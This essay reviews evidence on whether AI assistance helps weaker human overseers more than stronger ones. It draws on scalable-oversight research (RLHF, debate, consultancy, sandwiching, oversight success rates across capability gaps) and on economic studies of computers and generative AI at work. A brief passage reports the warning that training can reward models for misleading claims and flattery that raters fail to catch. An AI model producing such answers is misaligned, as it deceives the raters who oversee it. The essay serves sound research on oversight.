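# Does AI assistance help weaker human overseers more than stronger ones?

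## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what the systems produce. A rater may compare two chatbot answers, or an engineer may review machine-written code, and the companies use these verdicts to train their models and test them before release. Increasingly, a second AI system helps the judge by looking up evidence, pointing out mistakes or recommending a verdict. Researchers call whoever gives the verdict, person or model, the overseer. Overseers differ a good deal in skill, which raises the question of whether AI assistance helps weaker ones more than stronger ones.

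Suppose a pharmacist and a novice with no medical training both check an AI-written answer about which painkillers a patient on blood thinners can take. Both have the same assistant, which searches the web and reports that the answer is accurate. If the assistant is right, the novice gains more, because without it she would have been close to guessing, while the pharmacist would probably have reached the correct verdict anyway. If the assistant is wrong because the answer leaves out a dangerous interaction, the pharmacist has some chance of noticing and the novice has almost none. The assistant can therefore greatly improve the novice's average accuracy and still leave her very unlikely to catch an error that could harm the patient.

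Small studies of other kinds of work show a similar difference in behaviour. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-analysis task with an AI agent. The experts broke plans into parts and questioned the agent's output, while the novices pasted it in and accepted it. In a study of AI-assisted exam-taking, *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), experts more often recognised and ignored the assistant's false statements. Neither study involved rating AI output for training, so the pharmacist's advantage remains a plausible guess.

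### Why developers need people's verdicts

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how developers train models on raters' verdicts. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses that a model has written, which is easier than writing good responses themselves. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to predict what raters prefer. The developer then trains the original model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because this process judges quality only by what raters endorse, raters who regularly approve confident mistakes lead the developer to train the model to make them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warn that once models become more capable than their raters, training can reward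 answers that merely look good, including misleading claims and flattery.

In some domains developers don't need raters, because a program can check a mathematical answer against a known solution or run code to see whether it works. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that for open-ended tasks, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that another language model scores one by one. Training then depends heavily on the quality of the scoring model, and somebody still has to choose the criteria. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives an example from financial services, where a model rewrites users' search queries. The quality of a rewrite depends on regulation and on each institution's terminology. Only a subject expert can judge that, and experts don't have time to judge as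 many rewrites as training normally requires.

Companies pay heavily for this kind of judgment. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the start-up Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. If an assistant let cheaper raters do the same work equally well, the savings would be large.

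People would still have a role even if AI raters became better at checking facts. Developers want models to respect human preferences, and Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI about what people prefer.

Better models make the checking harder. Shah and colleagues imagine a person grading a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The move may be excellent for reasons the grader cannot see. A more ordinary case is a legal contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: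 "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

An AI assistant is the obvious remedy, but it creates a problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a dependency trap. People most want AI help where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, and they need human judgment to be confident that the help is reliable there.

### Scalable oversight and its methods

Scalable oversight is the field that works on this problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition, which is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues compare this with a 2016 definition from Dario Amodei and co-authors, which is about making good use of a limited amount of human oversight and so fits the problem of volume better than the problem of difficulty.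 Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because, Jain and colleagues explain, "scalable" can also suggest covering a large number of inputs. Their goal, as Shah and colleagues describe it, is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on it.

The most direct method is rater assistance, in which a person gives the verdict after seeing an AI's critique, evidence or recommendation. For the thousand-page contract, an assistant trained to find flaws could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they are flawed.

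In consultancy, a single AI (the "consultant") argues for one answer, and the overseer (the "judge") may question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses consultancy as a baseline and assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge. A chatbot is presumably wrong less than half the time, though. Debate adds a second AI that argues for the opposing answer, in the hope that each AI will expose the other's mistakes. Amplification splits a hard question into easier ones, which AI assistants answer, and a person combines the answers.

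Most of the evidence on these methods comes from experiments. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues reported no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Two meanings of "weak"

Writers on oversight use "weak" in two senses and often switch between them. An overseer can be weak compared with other overseers. The natural measure of this is unaided accuracy, the share of items the overseer judges correctly without AI help. By that measure, the pharmacist is strong and the novice is weak. An overseer can also be weak compared with the AI under review, and this shortfall is the capability gap. A pharmacist with higher unaided accuracy than every other rater still has a large capability gap if the model is far better at pharmacology than she is.

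Most technical work is about the capability gap. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the weak judges are language models such as GPT-3.5, and the debaters run on the more capable Gemini Pro 1.5. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes another line of research, on training strong models with weak supervision, which assumes that the human is weak. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures the gap on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one. It considers chains of AI overseers, in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% of the time in a wargame. These figures give reason to worry about wide gaps, but an employer cannot use them to tell which of two human raters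 would gain more from an assistant.

In "sandwiching" experiments, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts, and the researchers then use experts or an answer key to check how well they did. The non-experts are weak in both senses. Bowman and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for everybody, since even the best experts may one day face models that know more than they do.

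In their own trial on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% when they could chat with the model, whose best score was 65.6%. But the researchers had hired five people for each of two tasks, and in each group one person did far better than the rest. On MMLU this person scored 84% unaided. The researchers left both high scorers out of the results because the design requires people who lack something the model can supply. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help. The exclusion seriously limits the study's use for comparing weaker and stronger overseers. The results show that assistance can raise the scores of people who start below the model's best score, but they omit the only people who started above it.

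Today's novices may also be a poor guide to how experts will do once models know more than the experts, as they already know more than novices. Unlike a novice, an expert would still know how evidence in her field works and which claims are suspicious. Whether this knowledge would help much against a far stronger model is an open question that experiments on novices alone cannot settle.

### Three meanings of "complement"

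An invented example helps separate some ideas that share a name. A novice and an expert each judge whether 100 AI-written answers are acceptable, and half of them are. Alone, the novice judges 60 correctly and the expert 85. They are then given an assistant that judges 88 correctly. The novice adopts its verdict every time. The expert overrules it on eight answers, rightly on six and wrongly on two.

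| | Correct alone | Correct with assistant | Gain | Assistant's 12 errors put right | Improvement on the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60 | 88 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert | 85 | 92 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The novice gains four times as much as the expert, but a company could use the assistant's verdicts instead of hers and lose no accuracy. The correction rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the human's final judgment is right. The novice's rate is zero, and the expert's is one half. If the novice would have got five of those twelve items right by herself, those five are cases of over-reliance, meaning that she accepted wrong advice where her own judgment was sound.

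**Levelling and skill complementarity.** Levelling means that assistance raises weaker people's performance more than stronger people's, so the gap between them shrinks, as it does here from 25 items to 4. This happens partly because an expert who starts at 85 has only 15 items left to gain. Skill complementarity is the opposite pattern, in which assistance helps more skilled people more. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, compare levelling to a crane, which nearly erases the difference between what a strong and a weak person can lift, and complementarity to a hammer, which does more in a strong hand. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) gives reasons why AI might work like the hammer: experts frame a problem more clearly, spot errors at once and can redirect a model with one good hint, while novices tend to accept the first output or start again.

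**Team complementarity.** A human and an AI show team complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing the errors of the human, the AI and the team. In the example, the expert's team makes 8 errors, while the expert alone makes 15 and the assistant alone makes 12, so the team shows complementarity. The novice's team does not, because it makes 12 errors, as many as the assistant alone.

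*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to pool 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The studies also measured outcomes other than accuracy, such as speed and creative quality, and their results varied widely, so neither average predicts how a given group of raters would do. The difference between the two comparisons still matters for oversight, because a study that reports only how much people improved with AI cannot show that they added anything to the AI's own judgment.

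Economists call two inputs **complements in production** when more of one raises what an extra unit of the other adds. Coin-flipping would get 50 of the 100 items right, so without the assistant the expert adds 35 correct verdicts. Once the company has the assistant, she adds 4. In this sense the assistant is a substitute for the expert, even though the two make a complementary team. The result would change if the assistant also let her review many more items a day.

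In comparisons with earlier technology, the measure of skill matters as much as the meaning of "complement". In the British evidence that Bigoni and colleagues describe, the claim that computers helped weaker workers more is closer to true if "weaker" means lower cognitive ability at the same level of education, but false if it means less education.

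## What computers did for workers of different skill

Computers spread through offices and factories from the 1970s, and economists have argued ever since about which workers gained. Most have measured skill by schooling alone, partly because data on cognitive ability were scarce.

### Supply, technology and the graduate premium

Much of this research starts from what Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, call the canonical model. It has two kinds of workers, high-skill and low-skill, which in practice usually means people with and without a degree. Each kind can only partly stand in for the other. Acemoglu and Autor write total output as

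$$Y=\left[(A_L L)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(A_H H)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *H* and *L* are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labour, and *A_H* and *A_L* describe how productive each is with the available technology. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other.

In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker of that kind would add to output. Differentiating *Y* gives that amount for each group, and dividing one by the other gives the relative wage:

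$$\ln\frac{w_H}{w_L}=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{A_H}{A_L}-\frac{1}{\sigma}\ln\frac{H}{L}$$

The last term is supply, and it lowers the graduate premium as the number of graduates rises. The term before it is technology. Skill-biased technical change is technology that raises the productivity of skilled workers, and the demand for them, relative to unskilled workers. In this model, a rise in *A_H/A_L* increases the relative demand for skilled workers only if *σ* is above one. Suppose new software lets each lawyer draft twice as many contracts. The larger supply of contracts makes each one worth less. If *σ* is above one, the extra output outweighs the drop in value and lawyers' relative pay rises, but if *σ* is below one, their relative pay falls.

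Katz and Murphy (1992) made the best-known estimate of *σ*, using American data for 1963 to 1987. They found that the graduate premium would have grown by about 2.7% a year if the ratio of graduates to non-graduates had stayed fixed. Each 1% rise in that ratio lowered the premium by about 0.61%, which implies that *σ* is about 1.6. Acemoglu and Autor (2023) repeat the estimate in their lecture slides.

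Suppose that in an economy with these values, graduates earn 1.5 times as much as non-graduates, and computers double graduates' relative productivity over ten years, which is roughly the pace the estimates imply. If the mix of workers stays the same, the relative wage rises by a factor of 2^0.388, or 1.31, and graduates end up earning 1.96 times as much as non-graduates. Now suppose that universities also expand, so that the ratio of graduates to non-graduates rises by half. That multiplies the relative wage by 1.5^−0.612, or 0.78. The two effects almost cancel, leaving graduates earning 1.53 times as much as non-graduates, so somebody who looked only at pay would miss the doubling of graduates' relative productivity.

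In *Working in an Immaterial World*, O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026) studied the United States, Britain and six EU countries from 1995 to 2019. They found that the graduate wage premium fell in most of these countries, starting in the early 2000s. They attribute the fall mainly to the growing supply of graduates, and find that investment in information and communication technology (ICT) was still associated with a higher premium.

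Pay is therefore an indirect guide to how an assistant affects a person's performance. If AI made accurate novices plentiful, an expert overseer's pay could fall without any change in her accuracy. Katz and Murphy's estimate has the further weakness of including no measure of computers. It uses a steady time trend to represent technology, so the trend also picks up anything else that steadily raised demand for graduates.

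### Routine and nonroutine tasks

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that the term "skill-biased" names the correlation between computer use and the employment of graduates without explaining it. To find the cause, they looked at the tasks that make up a job. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as with bookkeeping or monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line. A task is nonroutine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down. Their examples include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque, which most adults do without effort.

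Their model has a simple production function:

$$Q=(L_R+C)^{1-\beta}L_N^{\beta}$$

*L_R* is routine labour, *L_N* is nonroutine labour, *C* is computer capital, and *β* lies between 0 and 1. Because *C* is added to *L_R*, computers replace routine workers one for one, and routine workers cannot earn more for a unit of work than a computer costs. As computers get cheaper, that wage falls. Firms also buy more computing, which gives each nonroutine worker more routine input and so raises their output. For example, a lawyer who can search every relevant case does better legal research. Workers choose the kind of task that suits them better. Highly educated workers have the advantage in nonroutine tasks, so demand for education rises.

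To test this, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of American occupations with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work declined from the 1970s, while nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew. This change was small in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers, and was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. It also happened at every level of education, so a better-educated workforce cannot be the main cause. They estimate that the task model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same.

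Judging an open-ended AI answer is a nonroutine task by this definition, so under the task account, we would expect computers to help the people who do it. But that prediction depends on what computers could do in 2003, when Autor and colleagues wrote that very few computer technologies drew inferences from models, solved novel problems or formed persuasive arguments. Language models now do all three. People using a search engine still had to reach a conclusion from the evidence it supplied, but an AI assistant can supply the conclusion too, which makes it much more of a substitute for their own judgment.

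### Two natural experiments

Firms with many graduates may buy more computers, in which case the correlation is weak evidence of what computers do. Two studies avoid this problem by using government policies that gave some workplaces better technology than others.

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, studied how wages and jobs changed within Norwegian municipalities as broadband coverage rose between 2001 and 2007. A national programme aimed to bring broadband to the whole country, but because public money was limited and the terrain difficult, some of the 428 municipalities got access points years before others. Nationwide trends and permanent differences between municipalities account for 88% of the variation in coverage. Changes in local conditions, such as income and industry, account for less than 1%, which suggests that the rollout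 did not follow changes in the local economy.

Going from no coverage to full coverage raised the hourly wages of people with a degree by about 1.8% and their employment rate by 2.1 percentage points. Wages fell by about 1.1% for people who had not finished high school. The estimated fall for people who had finished high school but had no degree was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

These figures cover everyone in the area, including people whose employers never signed up for broadband. For firms that did, Akerman and colleagues estimated output elasticities, the percentage increase in output from 1% more of a given kind of labour. The elasticity rose from about 0.07 to 0.26 for graduate labour and fell from about 0.66 to 0.53 for other labour. These estimates describe early adopters, which tended to have more graduates and computers already. In the short run, only about a fifth of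 the rise in graduates' productivity reached their wages, which is another reason to be careful about inferring performance from pay.

The Norwegian data also support the task account. Each 10-point rise in coverage raised pay in jobs heavy in abstract tasks (roughly, nonroutine cognitive ones) by 0.9% relative to jobs light in them. It lowered pay in jobs heavy in routine tasks by 0.2% relative to jobs light in those tasks. Both estimates barely changed when the researchers controlled for education, so part of the benefit depended on the work people did rather than their qualifications.

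The second study, Gaggl and Wright's *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, examines a British tax allowance. From April 2000 to March 2004, small firms could deduct the full cost of computers, software and communications equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. Eligibility nearly always depended on having no more than 50 employees. A firm with 49 employees is much like a firm with 52, so Gaggl and Wright treat any sudden jump at the threshold as an effect of the allowance. They found no sign that firms had stayed small to qualify. Firms just below the threshold spent about £71,000 a year more on software and £13,000 more on hardware than firms just above it. Their workers' pay and hours also differed.

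| Kind of work | Weekly pay | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine cognitive (managers, professionals, technicians) | +£42 | +0.5 |
| Routine cognitive (sales, clerical, administrative) | −£9 | −0.5 |
| Nonroutine manual (services) | no clear change | no clear change |
| Routine manual (production, repair) | no clear change | no clear change |

The gain for managers and professionals is about 8% of average pay for that group in small firms. The loss for clerical and sales staff is about 4%, but the evidence is weaker. Pay also became more unequal among managers and professionals.

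All these effects disappeared after the allowance expired, which is odd, since computers and software last for years. Larger firms may have caught up, or some small firms may have abandoned the changes they had made, but Gaggl and Wright call the finding "something of a mystery". Their study is good evidence that new computers at first favoured people in analytic jobs, but much weaker evidence about whether the advantage lasts.

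### Losses in the middle

In many places, workers with a middling education lost most as computers spread. Many of them had routine jobs such as bookkeeping and machine operation. Cleaning and care work, which often requires less schooling, was harder to computerise. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that computers simply help people more the more educated they are, since the least educated should then have lost most.

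Gaggl and Wright cite two studies of this pattern, which economists call job polarisation. Autor and Dorn compared local labour markets in the United States. Places that had historically relied on routine work adopted more computers, and their wages and employment rose at the top and bottom of the skill range relative to the middle. Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen compared 11 countries over 25 years and found that industries where ICT grew fastest shifted demand from middle-educated workers to highly educated ones, with little effect on the least educated. In Norway, however, the clearest wage loss was at the bottom.

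A polarising technology can narrow the gap between weak and middling workers while widening the gap between middling and strong ones. An experiment that tests for levelling by comparing one group of novices with one group of experts would miss this.

### Did using a computer raise a person's pay?

*Computers and Pay* (Green, Felstead and colleagues, 2007) reports that British workers who used computers in 2006 earned 63% more on average than those who didn't, and reviews the long debate about why. Krueger started that debate in 1993, when he estimated from American data that using a computer at work raised pay by 10% to 15%. An effect of that size could explain a good part of the rising return to schooling.

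In a 1997 reply, DiNardo and Pischke found that German workers who used pencils at work earned a premium similar to the one for computers. Knowing how to use a pencil is unlikely to raise a person's pay by 13%. Office workers use pencils, and they earn more for other reasons. DiNardo and Pischke argued that the computer premium could likewise exist because employers had given computers to people who were already better paid.

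Green and colleagues consider the pencil critique unsubstantiated, because DiNardo and Pischke had few measures of what people's jobs involved. When Dickerson and Green controlled for many other job skills in richer British data, the pencil premium disappeared but the computer premium remained. Spitz-Oener found the same in more recent German data. But Handel, using American data for 1991, found that controls for job tasks and earlier pay greatly reduced the computer premium and in one version removed it.

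Studies that follow the same people over time, or compare twins, tend to find a smaller pay premium for computer use. In France, Entorf and Kramarz found that workers' pay rose little when they started using a computer, but rose about 1% with each year of experience using one. An American study of 381 pairs of twins found a 7% premium that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Green and colleagues note that the sample was also too small to rule out Krueger's estimate of 10%.

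Their own estimate for 2006, which controls for education and many other skills, is that each step up a scale of computing skill from 0 to 4 went with 5.3% more pay for men and 6.0% more for women. The return was larger in jobs that demanded above-average skill at influencing other people, which is another case of skill complementarity. The premium was probably real in Britain, but it was far smaller than the raw gap and its size varied with the country and the period, so I think neither side of the dispute was entirely right.

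The pencil problem could easily recur in studies of oversight. If accurate raters choose to use an AI assistant more often than inaccurate ones, comparing users with non-users will make the assistant look better than it is. Assigning the assistant at random avoids this bias.

### The British result on ability

These studies all sort workers by schooling or by job. *College, cognitive ability, and socioeconomic disadvantage* (Ichino, Rustichini and Zanella, 2026, *Review of Economic Studies*) adds a direct measure of cognitive ability. The paper is mainly about the expansion of British universities, and its finding about technology comes from a model of that expansion.

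The data come from Understanding Society, a large household survey that tested people's word recall, subtraction, number series, and verbal and numerical ability between 2011 and 2013. The main sample is 17,890 white people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984 who had the school qualifications needed to apply to university. Ichino and colleagues divide them into three cohorts by the years in which they turned 20, and into three ability groups by their scores relative to others born in the same year. University does not seem to have raised graduates' scores, although they took the tests as adults. In another survey, which tested one group of people at ages 5, 10 and 34, the gap between future graduates and the rest did not grow after age 10.

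Their model extends the canonical one from two groups of workers to six, with two levels of education and three of ability. Leaving aside overall productivity, output is

$$Q\propto\left(\sum_{k}\sum_{j}a(k,j)\,x(k,j)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *x(k,j)* is the number of workers with education *k* and ability *j*, and *a(k,j)* is a weight for how productive technology makes them. They take *ρ* to be 0.584 from an earlier British study, which corresponds to a *σ* of about 2.4. Technical change is education-biased if it raises graduates' weight relative to non-graduates' at every level of ability. It is ability-biased if it raises the weight of abler people relative to less able people with the same education.

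The researchers infer the weights from pay and numbers because nobody observes them directly. As in the two-group example, if a group's relative pay does not fall while its relative numbers grow, its relative productivity has risen. The ratios below follow from their estimates.

| Ratio of productivity weights | Turned 20 in 1960–74 | 1975–89 | 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top to bottom ability group, among graduates | 3.28 | 2.58 | 2.51 |
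| Top to bottom ability group, among non-graduates | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Graduates to non-graduates, bottom ability group | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Graduates to non-graduates, middle ability group | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Graduates to non-graduates, top ability group | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

The first two rows fall, so ability came to matter less among people with the same education. Among non-graduates, the difference between ability groups almost vanished. The other three rows are higher at the end than at the start, so graduates' advantage over non-graduates grew at every level of ability. (What an extra worker adds depends partly on how scarce that kind of worker is, so a ratio below one does not mean that graduates produced less.) In every cohort the ratio of graduates to non-graduates is highest in the top ability group, so a degree and high ability still reinforced each other.

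Pay changed in a similar way. The predicted lifetime earnings of the least able graduates rose strongly from the first cohort to the last, while those of more able graduates fell slightly. The overall graduate premium stayed flat, although it rose in the United States over much of the same period.

Ichino and colleagues explain the result with an example of two equally educated architects. Computer-aided design may help the less able architect more, because the more able one needs less help. They also cite a study by Tafti in which surgical robots reduced the best surgeons' advantage over weaker ones.

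This account is plausible, but the evidence that computers caused the change is indirect. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, acknowledge that the later cohorts differed from the first in many social and economic ways besides exposure to computers. The data also cover only one country, and the pay records begin only in 2009, so the early careers of people born in the 1940s are statistical reconstructions.

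The timing also raises a doubt. Among graduates, nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second cohorts. The ratio hardly moved for the third cohort, which had computers for most or all of its working life. One might expect a larger change there if computers were the main cause. Ichino and colleagues support the computer explanation by showing that the ability gap also narrowed within nonroutine jobs and within cognitive jobs, where computers should have helped most. They call this evidence only suggestive because they know people's occupations only at the time of the survey and have no occupation data for 5,011 people, most of them from the oldest cohort.

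Other research is divided. Bigoni and colleagues cite work by Castex and Dechter and by Deming as finding that the labour market came to reward cognitive ability less, and work by Lochner, Park and Shin as finding the same for unmeasured skills among people of equal education. They contrast this with work by Lemieux, by Lindley and McIntosh, and by Autor, Goldin and Katz, which points to growing wage inequality within education groups. Gaggl and Wright's finding that inequality grew among managers and professionals also counts somewhat against levelling.

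The two sets of findings can both be true, because pay inequality among graduates depends on more than the reward for ability. It can also grow because graduates' abilities become more varied, or because pay comes to depend more on their subject or job. Studies that measure ability directly are therefore better evidence on levelling than studies that measure only the spread of wages, so the British result is worth taking seriously, though it is far from settled.

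### Which measure is closer to an overseer's skill

The two histories suggest opposite answers for oversight, so it matters whether an overseer's skill is more like schooling or more like ability. The pharmacist judges answers about painkillers better than the novice because she has studied pharmacology. A novice who is very quick at number series still won't know which drugs are dangerous with blood thinners. When a company chooses between specialists and untrained raters, schooling in the right subject is the closer measure of skill. Two pharmacists with the same training may still differ in unaided accuracy, and cognitive ability, experience and care are better guides to that difference.

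If the history carried over directly, AI assistance would widen the gap between pharmacists and novices and narrow the gap among pharmacists. The first prediction is less certain, because graduates gained from computers partly because they held different jobs from other workers. Computers did bookkeepers' work but helped lawyers with theirs. A pharmacist and a novice who rate the same answers with the same assistant are doing the same job, so this reason for a widening gap does not apply to them. The architects using design software are a closer comparison, although they share the same training and the pharmacist and novice do not.

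## Who gains most from generative AI at work

The history of computers is hard to apply to oversight, partly because graduates and non-graduates mostly held different jobs. Studies of generative AI often avoid this problem by giving people of different skill the same task and assistant. Weaker participants gained more in most of these studies, but stronger participants gained more in a smaller number.

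In one of the first studies, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professional writing tasks to 444 people with college degrees and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by about 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by about 0.83 standard deviations, according to *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). People who had written worse without it gained more. Dell'Acqua and co-authors later found the same pattern among 758 management consultants. Those who started in the lower half improved by about 43%, compared with 17% for the upper half.

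### Customer-support agents

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 agents who gave technical support for a large American software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and helped owners of small American businesses through text chats lasting about 40 minutes. The AI assistant, which ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, monitored each chat and suggested replies that the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

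The company gave agents the assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because only two people could run the training sessions. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how each agent's work changed with how work changed over the same months among agents who did not have the assistant yet. Managers decided who went first, so this was not a randomised trial. But a pilot that gave the assistant to about 25 randomly chosen agents produced similar results.

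The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, success rate and customer satisfaction before they got the assistant. The weakest fifth solved 36% more problems per hour, while the strongest fifth showed no significant change. With the assistant, the strongest agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Agents in their first month also gained more than those with longer experience. Agents with more than a year in the job finished each chat slightly faster but solved no more problems per hour.

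Weak agents might have improved without the assistant, since people often do better after an unusually bad spell. The researchers checked for this and found little sign of it, because strong agents' output also rose after they got the assistant.

The small fall in quality among the best agents matters for oversight. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted these agents or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average. Strong agents followed about as many as weak ones, so their skill did not make them more selective. All groups followed more suggestions over time, including the strong agents whose work had become slightly worse.

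Strong workers elsewhere have been warier of AI. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found a usage rate of 39.3% among the weakest fifth of agents and 18.3% among the strongest fifth. The assistant improved service on average, but we can't tell from the usage rates alone whether the strongest agents were avoiding bad suggestions or missing good ones.

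### People with different amounts of education

Workers in the same job at the same company tend to have similar schooling, so workplace studies cannot easily compare education groups. Cruces and colleagues instead recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina through survey companies. They classified 654 people who had completed more than half of a university or other post-school course as highly educated. The other 520 had completed less than half of such a course or had stopped at a high-school diploma.

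Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a short report with a chart and a table, then write back with a solution. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had already been given the report. An AI model graded the replies, with two thirds of the score for content and one third for writing. Two economics students graded a tenth of the replies by hand, and the correlation between their scores and the AI's was above 0.9.

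| | Less educated | More educated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the assistant | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| Gain from access to the assistant | 1.242 | 0.834 | |
| Score with the assistant | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |

The scores are in standard deviations, measured from the average of the less educated group without AI. (The last row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) The assistant closed three quarters of the gap between the two groups, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Less educated people with the assistant also did much better than more educated people without it. The effect of using AI may be larger than this, since 16% of the people who had the assistant never used it during the task, and about 13% of the people without it seem to have used AI from outside the experiment.

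Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The more educated group led by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had worked without the assistant and by 0.200 among those who had used it, but the difference between these leads was not statistically significant. The less educated group still kept a modest gain of 0.171 from having used the assistant. The narrowing of the gap was therefore much clearer in the emails people sent than in what they understood.

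This result goes against the simple prediction that AI would widen the gap between education groups, as computers did. But Cruces and colleagues deliberately chose a task that required no specialist knowledge, whereas a novice judging advice about blood thinners lacks medical knowledge that she cannot find in the report on her screen.

### Debaters, chess players and students

Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, ran a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in the spring of 2023. Every student first debated once without ChatGPT. Half the students, chosen at random, then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and used it to prepare for further debates, while the rest used ordinary internet sources. In each debate, each student spoke for three minutes and later had two minutes to answer the opponent. Three expert judges who knew nothing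 about the experiment scored the recordings out of 50.

Students with ChatGPT scored about 2% higher on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But students with merit scholarships averaged 33.75 with ChatGPT and 30.2 without it, a difference of almost 12%. Among the other students, the difference was only 1.5%. ChatGPT also helped students who had done well in the first debate, but not those who had done badly.

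The judges' marks for the credibility of a speaker's evidence are especially relevant to oversight. ChatGPT raised these marks by about 1.8 points out of 10 among scholarship students. Among the other students, the marks fell slightly, possibly by chance, and those students improved only in the clarity of their position. Roldán-Monés suggests that ChatGPT supplies relevant evidence but that picking out the good material takes ability.

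The evidence for this is thin. Only about 21 of the students had merit scholarships, and they account for 60 of the 364 scored performances, so a few unusual debaters could have produced the result. Roldán-Monés also reports two different figures for the gain among students who did well in the first debate, 0.47 standard deviations in the introduction and 0.8 in the results.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied how people learn from AI feedback rather than how they work with AI assistance. They analysed about 400,000 games that 52,000 people played against computer opponents on Lichess, a chess website. After a game, a player can ask a chess program far stronger than any human to grade every move and show better ones. Players did this for 21% of the games they won but only 11% of those they lost, although they can usually learn more from a loss. Stronger players were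 more willing to study their losses.

Stronger players also improved nearly twice as much as weaker ones with each game they had the program analyse. This comparison includes the effect of motivation, since keen players seek more feedback and practise harder. When Riedl and Bogert corrected for motivation, the average effect of the feedback was zero. The correction is open to doubt, because it relies partly on when players first used the feature, which they also chose. The study is good evidence that stronger people make better use of optional help, but weak evidence that the help itself widened the gap.

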